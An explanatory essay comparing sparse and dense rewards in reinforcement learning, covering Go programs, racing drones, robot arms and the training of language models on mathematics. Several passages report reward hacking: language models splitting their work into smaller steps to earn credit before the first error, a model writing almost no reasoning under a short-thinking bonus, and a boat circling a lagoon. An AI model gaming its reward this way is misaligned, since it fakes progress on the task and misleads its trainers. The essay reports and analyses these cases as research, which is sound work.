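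In several of those games the position was balanced, and the program attacked recklessly to increase its score when it could have settled for a narrow win. It also seemed unwilling to sacrifice a few stones for a better result. The reward may favour some of the gambling. But a sacrifice that improves the final result also improves the margin, so the reluctance to sacrifice looks more like a failure of learning than behaviour the reward favours. The researchers trained only one program on the margin, so bad luck in training may explain part of the gap.

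Margins do less harm in small doses. KataGo, the program described in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), gets 1 or −1 for the result plus

c × (2/π) × arctan( (x − x₀)/b )

where x is the final margin, x₀ is the margin it currently expects, b is the width of the board and c was first 0.5 and later 0.4. However large the margin, the extra term always stays between −c and c. For the choice above, with c at 0.5, x₀ at zero and a full-sized board, the safe move is worth about 0.81 and the gamble about −0.40. *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2019) calls the curve ad hoc and hand-tuned, but adds that it works well in practice.

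KataGo's designer included the margin of victory because a program trained only to win plays slack moves once it is ahead, which makes it less useful for analysing people's games and for playing with a handicap. Okun reported from a 2017 summit in Wuzhen that AlphaGo let the Chinese champion Ke Jie get within half a point of it. Such play is fine if only winning matters, but if people want to learn the best move in every position, the margin is part of the true objective, and a reward for the result alone leaves it out.

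### Racing drones

*Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio, 2025) makes a similar comparison with small drones that race through a series of gates. Most learned racing controllers get a progress reward, which measures how much closer the drone has moved to the next gate since the previous step. This reward favours flying straight between gates and penalises moving away from the next gate.

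The researchers' alternative gives 10 points for passing a gate while in the lead, 5 for passing it while behind, and 50 for completing a lap first. It also penalises crashing and turning sharply. They call this reward sparse, but it is much less sparse than AlphaGo's. A drone that flies a six-gate lap in 6.4 seconds passes a gate about every 53 decisions.

They first trained single drones in simulation with each kind of reward, on two tracks, with and without obstacles. For each drone, the table shows how many of 50 three-lap attempts it completed and its average lap time.

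| Track | Progress reward | Gate and lap rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Figure of eight | 100%, 4.76 s | 100%, 5.29 s |
| Figure of eight with obstacles | 0% | 98%, 5.72 s |
| Complex | 98%, 5.68 s | 94%, 6.42 s |
| Complex with obstacles | 0% | 0% |

Drones trained with the progress reward were faster on open tracks but never finished a lap on tracks with obstacles. The researchers had placed the obstacles so that a drone had to fly away from the next gate before it could reach it, and they attribute the failures to the progress reward discouraging this detour.

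Unless discounting is very steep, the progress reward still ranks a detour above getting stuck. Suppose the gate is 5 metres away and the drone has to back off by 1 metre to get round an obstacle. It loses 1 point and then gains 6, ending with 5, the same as for flying straight to the gate. A drone that gets stuck 3 metres short has only 2 points. The learner presumably failed because it never got far enough past the initial loss to discover the higher total.

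Pasumarti and colleagues acknowledge that if the obstacles are fixed, the designer could plan a rough route first and reward progress along it. This would work only if she could find the route herself, and it would fail if the obstacles moved.

The researchers then trained two drones against each other with the gate and lap rewards. In simulated races against drones trained in the other ways, the resulting policy won 91% of the time on average, including on the tracks with obstacles. Against the drone trained with the progress reward, it won all 50 races on the open figure of eight and 42 of 50 on the open complex track. Adding a reward for overtaking to the progress reward didn't help, and often made the drones lose more races.

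Most of this improvement came from competition rather than sparsity, since a drone trained alone with the same kind of reward was slower on open tracks and failed on the hardest one. A rival that improves at the same rate keeps the reward informative, as self-play does in Go, because a drone that already passes every gate can still earn more by passing them first.

The competitive policy also transferred better to real drones. Its average speed was 0.43 metres per second lower than in simulation, compared with 0.76 for the policy trained on progress, and it was the only policy to complete the real figure of eight with obstacles. But the researchers ran only three real races for each pair of policies. Against the drone trained with both progress and overtaking rewards, which flew erratically, the competitive policy crashed in all three races, and each was a draw.

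### Starting dense and ending sparse

An agent sometimes learns nothing from sparse rewards, as with the single drone on the complex track with obstacles and the capture-the-flag programs rewarded only for winning. In such cases, a frequent reward that leads to a mediocre policy is still an improvement, and designers can try to withdraw it once the agent starts to succeed.

Luo, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Balance Between Efficient and Effective Learning*, tested this with a simulated robot arm that had to touch a block. A camera and a neural network estimated the block's position, with an average error of about 1.4 centimetres. The dense reward was

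1 − tanh(10d)

where d is the estimated distance in metres, with a full point within 3 centimetres. The sparse reward was 1 for touching the block and 0 otherwise. Their schedule used the dense reward for a fixed number of episodes and the sparse one after that.

With the sparse reward alone, the arm learned much more slowly and touched the block in 95% of the final tests, while the other methods all reached 100%. The researchers also scored every policy by the dense reward, calculated from the block's true position over 200 steps. The arm trained on the sparse reward alone reached about 120 points at best, well below the others. The schedule beat the dense reward alone by about 10 points. These are averages of only three runs.

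In this experiment the dense reward was inaccurate, not biased towards a familiar method. A gripper 5 centimetres from the block should earn 0.54 points per step, but if the camera places the block 1.4 centimetres too far away, the gripper earns 0.44. Touch doesn't have this error, so after switching to it the learner can correct what it learned from the camera. When Luo and colleagues turned the camera by a few degrees to make the estimates worse, the schedule's results hardly changed.

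A schedule may work less well when the dense reward has taught the learner the wrong method. In the example with two methods, suppose the designer sets w to zero after the learner has settled on the familiar one. The unfamiliar method is now the best policy, but the learner's clumsy attempts at it still succeed only 20% of the time, against 60% for the familiar one. If the learner has almost stopped trying anything else, removing the step score comes too late to change its method.

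AlphaGo's training followed a schedule of this kind. Its network first learned to predict the moves of human experts in 30 million positions, which gave it immediate feedback on every move, and then learned from wins and losses. It still found moves that experts rejected. But according to Baker and Fan, it usually played the standard corner sequences it had learned from people, which may or may not have been the best ones.

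When the complete program looked ahead, the network trained to imitate people suggested better moves to consider than the stronger network trained on results. Silver and colleagues presume this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while training on results concentrates on the single best one. So outcome rewards, too, can narrow a learner's behaviour.

Another possibility is to keep the reward sparse and make success easier at first. Vasan and colleagues trained two real robot arms using a test for reaching the target that started lenient and became stricter. This lets the arm succeed early without rewarding it for taking a particular route. They present this as a single demonstration, with no comparison, and the method works only for goals that have a natural easier version.

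### Unfamiliar behaviour that should lose points

In the cases so far, the unfamiliar method really was better. But the boat that circled in a lagoon was also doing something its designers hadn't thought of, and you can't distinguish a discovery from an exploit by the reward alone.

One of Vasan and colleagues' physical robot arms was counted as successful when a bean bag filled more than 12% of its camera image. Suppose a cup of the same colour could also pass that test. An arm that learned to approach the cup might have a measured success rate of 80% but a true rate of 50%. A dense reward that favoured the familiar method, which truly succeeds 60% of the time, would then steer the learner away from a mistake. Without that reward, the learner would have only the success test to guide it.

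To tell the two apart, someone has to check the results in a way the training reward doesn't, such as by watching where the arm goes. If the check confirms an exploit, the designer can fix the test or penalise the fault itself, which does less damage than penalising every departure from the usual route. Under Pasumarti and colleagues' reward, for example, a drone loses points for crashing but not for leaving the straight line between gates. However, a designer can write such a penalty only for faults she has thought of.

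Whether a behaviour should be penalised sometimes depends on what people want from the task. In one real race, the leading drone defended a narrow lead by taking a wide line into a gate, forcing its rival outwards into the gate's frame. The researchers count the manoeuvre as a sign of sophisticated strategy, but the stewards of a human race might disqualify a pilot for it. The reward had no term for causing a rival to crash, so it did not penalise the drone.

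## Rewards for steps and rewards for final answers in language models

Mathematics problems avoid some of this ambiguity, because whether an answer is right doesn't depend on how the solver reached it. When people train a language model on such problems, a program usually compares the model's final answer with the known one and gives 1 point if they match and 0 otherwise. This is an *outcome reward*. Like AlphaGo's reward, it comes only at the end, and the model may write thousands of words before receiving it. A *process reward* grades the intermediate steps as well.

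### Learning from a group of answers

GRPO, which earlier served as the comparison for training on error messages, learns from outcome rewards by comparing each answer with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the answer's *advantage*, which Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, define as

A = (R − R̄) / s

where R is the answer's reward, R̄ is the group's average reward and s is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. (A tiny constant prevents division by zero.)

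If one answer in a group of eight is right, its advantage is 2.65 and the advantage of each of the others is −0.38. If four are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has −1. The model learns nothing from a group whose answers are all right or all wrong.

| Chance of a right answer | Groups of eight all wrong | Groups of eight all right | Mixed groups |
|---|---|---|---|
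| 1% | 92% | 0% | 8% |
| 10% | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| 50% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 99% |
| 99% | 0% | 92% | 8% |

At a 1% success rate, the model needs about 13 groups on average to get one it can learn from. Larger groups help, but even with 64 answers per group, more than half would contain no correct answer.

Even a mixed group gives only a crude lesson, because GRPO penalises the correct lines of a failed solution along with the mistake.

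### Where process rewards come from

People can read a solution and mark each step right or wrong. This takes a lot of work, so researchers train another model, called a process reward model, on these labels and use it to grade new solutions. Some graders learn from final answers alone.

Another method stops one of the model's own solutions partway and has the model finish it several times. The share of these continuations that reach the right answer estimates the partial solution's value. Singh, Chen and colleagues cut each solution into six segments and sampled up to four continuations from each of the five cuts. A segment's credit is the estimated value at its end minus the estimated value at its start.

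Suppose a model has an even chance of solving a problem and writes a solution that turns out to be wrong. From the start, through the five cuts, to the end, the estimated values might be

0.5, 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 0.25, 0, 0

The six segments then get credits of 0, 0.25, 0, −0.5, −0.25 and 0. The fourth segment probably contains the worst mistake, although nobody has read it. The credits add up to −0.5, which is the final result minus the initial chance of success, because the method is undiscounted potential-based shaping with the estimated chance of success as the potential.

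The method works only if the model sometimes reaches the right answer. If its chance of success stays at 1% throughout a solution, all 20 continuations from a given cut will fail 82% of the time, giving that cut an estimated value of zero. Sampled continuations help with a hard problem only if some partial solutions make success much more likely.

### Rewarding the steps before the first error

Wrong solutions often contain correct steps. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, used a process reward model to find the first error in each of 3,000 wrong solutions. In 88% of them, at least one correct step came before the error, and on average these correct steps made up 34% of the solution.

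Their training method rewards these steps. In a wrong solution, each token before the first error gets a reward of 0.5 and each later token gets 0. In a right solution, every token gets 1. The method then subtracts the group's average. If all eight solutions in a group are wrong and each is correct for the first 34% of its length, the average is 0.17. Tokens before the first error then end up with 0.33 and later tokens with −0.17, whereas GRPO would give every token zero.

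Liu and colleagues' method also helps when two solutions start the same way and only one goes wrong later. GRPO encourages the shared steps in the correct solution and discourages them in the wrong one. Liu and colleagues' method discourages them less, and for one stronger model they removed the penalty on these steps.

They also prove a result about a tree of reasoning steps with H levels, in which few paths lead to the right answer. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a standard learning algorithm needs at least about 2ᴴ/H samples with an outcome reward, but at most about H with their reward. With 20 levels, that is roughly 52,000 samples compared with 20, up to constant factors. The corridor with 20 junctions has a similar difference between a reward at the exit and a reward for each correct turn. In both cases, the improvement depends on recognising a correct step before anyone has reached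 the goal.

The improvement in practice was much smaller. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on eight sets of problems, most from mathematics competitions. The method in the fourth column adds the process reward model's average step score to the outcome reward.

| Model | Before training | Outcome reward | Outcome and average step score | Reward for steps before the first error |
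|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 20.2 | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 16.8 | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.1 | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

Rewarding the steps before the first error raised accuracy by 1.4 to 1.9 points over the outcome reward alone. Gains of this size can depend on how well researchers tune the comparison. In experiments by Singh, Chen and colleagues, doubling the learning rate raised one small model's accuracy by 1.9 points with no change to the reward.

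All three models did worse with the average step score than with the outcome reward alone, even though the score came from the same kind of grader. Liu and colleagues argue that nobody can say exactly what a step should score, but that the first error has a definite location, so researchers can check how well a grader finds it. On a set of wrong solutions with known errors, their grader found the right step 63% of the time. It placed the error too early in 25% of cases and too late in 7%, which is the only kind of miss that rewards a mistake, and it found no error in the rest.

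The new reward didn't seem to make the models' answers less varied. With 128 attempts at each problem from two years of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a secondary school competition, the three models solved 2.5 to 6.6 percentage points more problems than after GRPO. With eight or 16 attempts, though, the strongest model did slightly worse.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues gave a model another chance at problems it had failed 32 times in a row. By continuing from the correct part of one of its failed attempts, the model solved eight such problems out of the 30 in one year's AIME. It had 32 further attempts from each failure, or up to 1,024 per problem, which makes the result less impressive.

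The models also learned to exploit the first version of the reward. They had to label their steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and they earned points for everything before the first wrong step. During training they divided their work into more and smaller steps. Splitting a long step that has a mistake near the end earns points for most of its text, because that text then comes before the first wrong step. The researchers largely stopped this by withholding the reward from the last stretch before the error, but they acknowledge that the method still depends on how the model divides its work.

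### Answers the model rarely gives

Many researchers think that reinforcement learning mostly makes a language model more likely to give answers it could already give. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) argues that sparse rewards cause this limit and that a good enough dense reward can overcome it.

One experiment trained models to produce a particular film quotation. The sparse reward required the exact words. The dense reward depended on how many insertions, deletions and substitutions were needed to turn the model's text into the quotation. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B produced the quotation 0.5% of the time. Training raised this to 10% with the sparse reward and to nearly 50% with the dense one.

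With only the sparse reward, a larger model improved from 3.5% to 99.9%. Another model never produced the quotation in 10,000 samples, and it still never did after training with the sparse reward.

The drawback of the dense reward in this task is that a text with one wrong word gets almost as much reward as the exact quotation. After the researchers taught a model the quotation by example, it did better with the sparse reward than with the dense one.

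Their other experiment used a single AIME problem, which asks for the number of pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy

12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so at least one factor must be zero. The first gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117.

If the model got the factors right but miscounted the pairs, an outcome reward would give it no credit. For the dense reward, another language model graded each attempt, giving partial credit for reaching any of five parts of the solution and more credit for later parts. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly 3.9% of the time before training, 10.2% after training with the sparse reward, and 92.2% after training with the dense reward.

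This is a large difference, but 3.9% isn't "almost never", since at that rate about 27% of groups of eight contain a right answer. Clay and colleagues also trained a version of the model to avoid the right answer until it no longer appeared in 128 samples. The right answer still didn't appear after further training with either reward, but the model earned more and more partial credit with the dense reward, so it was learning some of the steps.

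The dense reward therefore made a rare answer common, but it didn't produce an answer the model had never given. The researchers could write such a good reward because they knew the solution, and they tested the model on the same problem it had trained on. They call the set-up idealised. The result shows that the sparse reward was holding the model back, but nobody can write this kind of dense reward for a problem that hasn't been solved.

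### What the extra feedback costs

A comparison of two rewards is misleading if one requires much more computing, so Singh, Chen and colleagues gave each training method the same computing budget. Most of the comparisons used a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and difficult problems from MATH, a standard collection.

With the step reward from sampled continuations, accuracy was 1.5 points higher than with GRPO's outcome reward alone after the same number of updates to the model, but 14.3 points lower after the same number of tokens. The four continuations from each cut made up 91% of all the text the model generated, so the same number of tokens allowed 584 updates with the outcome reward and only 50 with the step reward.

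Counting tokens exaggerates the cost somewhat, because a computer can generate many continuations at once and doesn't train on them. At equal training time, the step reward was 7.8 points behind. Fewer continuations reduced the gap but didn't close it:

| Continuations from each cut | Equal tokens | Equal training time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | −14.3 | −7.8 |
| 2 | −11.2 | −5.1 |
| 1 | −6.8 | −2.2 |

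The figures are differences in percentage points from training with the outcome reward alone. These comparisons stopped when the faster method had used up its token budget, so the researchers ran another set long enough for training with the outcome reward to use up its budget too. They tried four versions of the step reward, including one that also trained on the continuations. None did better than the outcome reward. The two closest were about 1.1 points behind, though for one of them the difference could have been due to chance.

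A partial solution's value can be estimated with less compute by predicting it from the model's internal activity. One version of this method put the model 0.7 points ahead at an equal number of tokens. But fitting the predictor lengthened training by almost a quarter, and at equal training time the model was 0.7 points behind.

A step reward can also be too strong. In a separate experiment with equal numbers of updates, a small weight on the step reward made little difference to accuracy, but a large weight lowered accuracy by 12.4 points. A test of the individual updates indicated that the step reward was still pushing the model in the right direction, but the model's answers had become much more random and it had moved far from the original model. The weight can therefore matter even without the problem in the earlier two-method example, where the step reward favoured the worse method.

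Choosing which problems to train on worked better than grading the steps. Before each update, the researchers' program predicted the model's chance of solving each of 24 problems, then trained it mainly on those closest to 50%. With the same number of tokens, this raised accuracy by 1.7 points for one model and 0.8 for another, but gave no clear gain for the other four models on the same set of problems.

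This selection produced more mixed groups in all the main comparisons, but accuracy rose in only some. So reducing the number of groups that provide no learning signal doesn't guarantee better learning. The selection helped mostly when the model failed more than half the time, which led the program to choose easier problems than average. Doubling the initial learning rate brought the ordinary method to within half a point of the selection method.

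The case against step rewards is limited because the comparisons at equal token counts used only Qwen models with at most 4 billion parameters and only mathematics problems with numerical answers. The solutions were also short, at most 380 tokens in the main experiment. With a limit of 768 tokens, step rewards trailed by 6.6 points instead of 14.3. Knowing where a solution went wrong may help more when the solution runs to thousands of tokens, but this experiment didn't test that.

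The model also solved these problems fairly often, reaching about 41% accuracy with the outcome reward by the end of training. The results are therefore weak evidence about problems that it solves 1% of the time, where it usually learns nothing from a group of answers. Singh, Chen and colleagues add that they adapted their step rewards from published methods. One of the original methods uses nine continuations at every reasoning step, and its developers reported that it outperformed GRPO.

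The results also don't contradict those of Liu and colleagues. Their grader only has to read a finished solution, and it lengthened each training step by about 10%. The overhead is this low because someone had already trained the grader to recognise errors in mathematics, and a new field may have no such grader.

### Unfamiliar reasoning

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave further reasons for avoiding process rewards in its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, a language model that reasons at length before answering. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct. Automatic grading wasn't reliable enough, and people couldn't label enough steps by hand. The researchers also expected the model to learn to exploit a trained grader, which they would then have to keep retraining.

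DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, without first showing it human examples of reasoning, because they hypothesized that human reasoning patterns might limit what the model explored. With rewards for right answers and for a required format, it learned to check its work and try other approaches, but it also switched between languages while reasoning. For the later model, they added a reward for keeping to one language. Rewarding this more familiar-looking reasoning slightly lowered performance, which the researchers accepted because people prefer reasoning they can read.

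Some process rewards favour familiar methods more directly. In *LambdaPO*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) add a reward for how closely a model's solution matches a reference solution. An outcome reward treats an attempt that fails at the last step the same as complete nonsense, and they want to distinguish the two. Their measure, ROUGE-L, is based on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even if other words come between them. If the two texts are equally long, the score is the number of words in this series divided by the number of words in either text.

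Suppose two correct solutions are the same length as the reference. One uses the reference's method and gets an overlap score of 0.6, and the other uses a different method and gets 0.2. Adding these scores to an outcome reward of 1 gives totals of 1.6 and 1.2. With the outcome reward alone, GRPO would get no training signal from a group in which every answer was correct. With the overlap score added, it would train the model to favor the reference's method.

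With the success rates from the earlier two-method example, the overlap reward would even favour the less reliable method, by 1.2 points to 1.0. This follows from the formula, and Yuan and colleagues do not report observing it. Favouring the reference method does no harm if it is the best one, or if people want the model to learn that specific method.

LambdaPO also changes how the model compares its answers. Instead of measuring each one against the group's average, it compares them in pairs. In a group of G answers, answer i gets the credit

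1/(G − 1) × Σ (Rᵢ − Rⱼ) × σ( (sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ )

where the sum is over the other answers j, s is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives an answer, τ is a constant, and σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Suppose a right answer is much less likely than a wrong one, so that (sᵢ − sⱼ)/τ is −3, and their rewards differ by 1 point. For this pair, the right answer gets a credit of only 0.05, while the wrong one gets −0.95. The model learns to avoid the likely mistake far more strongly than it learns to repeat the unlikely success. Rescaling the credits within the group, which Yuan and colleagues leave optional, would reduce this imbalance.

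Even a reward that doesn't specify a method can stop a model from reasoning well. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had a language model write 50 reward functions. They combined each one with fixed rewards for the right answer and the required format, and used them to train a 3-billion-parameter model on primary-school word problems. With the fixed rewards alone, the model solved 43.8% of the 1,319 test problems.

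One of the 50 reward functions gave 5 points for a right answer after at most 30 words of thinking, and fewer points for a right answer after more. The model trained with it wrote almost no reasoning and then gave an arbitrary number. It got 1,270 of the 1,319 answers wrong.

The bonus went only to right answers, so this model rarely earned it. Under the fixed rewards, an exactly right answer earned 3 points and a wrong one usually lost 1.5. Ignoring partial credit for near misses, the model averaged about −1.2 points per answer, including the bonus, while a model that solved 43.8% of the problems would have averaged about 0.5 without any bonus. The model therefore learned this behaviour even though it didn't earn more reward than ordinary reasoning.

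Ahmadi and colleagues think the bonus for short thinking dominated training before the model had learned to solve the problems. That explanation is uncertain, since a bonus for right answers has no effect if the model never gives one. The failure recurred when they trained a model with five of the functions chosen at random, including this one. That model solved only 2.4% of the problems.

Another reward function directly penalised useful reasoning by giving 3 points for 100 to 400 characters of thinking and subtracting 1 point otherwise. The model learned to stop partway through harder problems and solved only 9.4% of the test set.

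However, the best of the 50 functions was just as crude. It gave up to 3 points for writing at least three lines of reasoning, whatever they contained, and with it the model solved 64.9% of the problems. Right answers contained more lines than wrong ones, and more of those lines contained arithmetic, so the model doesn't seem to have simply padded its answers.

This figure probably overstates how much the function helped. The researchers chose the best function by its score on the test problems, which favours lucky runs. They also counted right answers in the wrong format as mistakes. For one combination of three functions, accepting any format raised accuracy from 58.5% to 67.7%, so some of the differences between reward functions come from formatting rather than reasoning.

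Scoring a step by sampled continuations is less biased towards human methods, because the score depends on whether the step leads to the right answer. But it also depends on what the model can already finish. If the model starts a promising but unfamiliar proof that it can't yet complete, most continuations will fail and the step will get a low value.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

The usual reply to these criticisms is that outcome rewards also teach bad reasoning, because they reinforce every step of a solution that ends in the right answer, including any wrong steps. Ahmadi and colleagues point out that outcome rewards can't reliably distinguish sound reasoning from superficial pattern matching that happens to work.

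An outcome reward can reinforce an invalid method that happens to give the right answer. For example, a model could simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The same method turns 12/24 into 1/4 instead of 1/2, so training on many fractions would discourage it, much as Karpathy's Pong network learned from many games that a good return was worth making. Invalid methods can still be reinforced if the training problems seldom expose the mistake, or if guessing often works. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time. If two of eight guesses are right, each right guess gets an advantage of 1.73.

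This argument describes what could happen but doesn't show how often it does. It is strongest when people need to rely on the reasoning itself, as in a proof. If only the answer matters and the test problems are varied enough, a method that keeps producing right answers may be good enough, even if it looks odd.

Some process rewards still credit invalid steps. Liu and colleagues' method looks for errors only in solutions with wrong answers, so it gives full reward for crossing out the sixes. Scoring the step by sampled continuations would reward it too, because it leads to the right answer. A grader can penalise the step only by judging whether it is valid, and may then also reject valid steps of a kind it has never seen.
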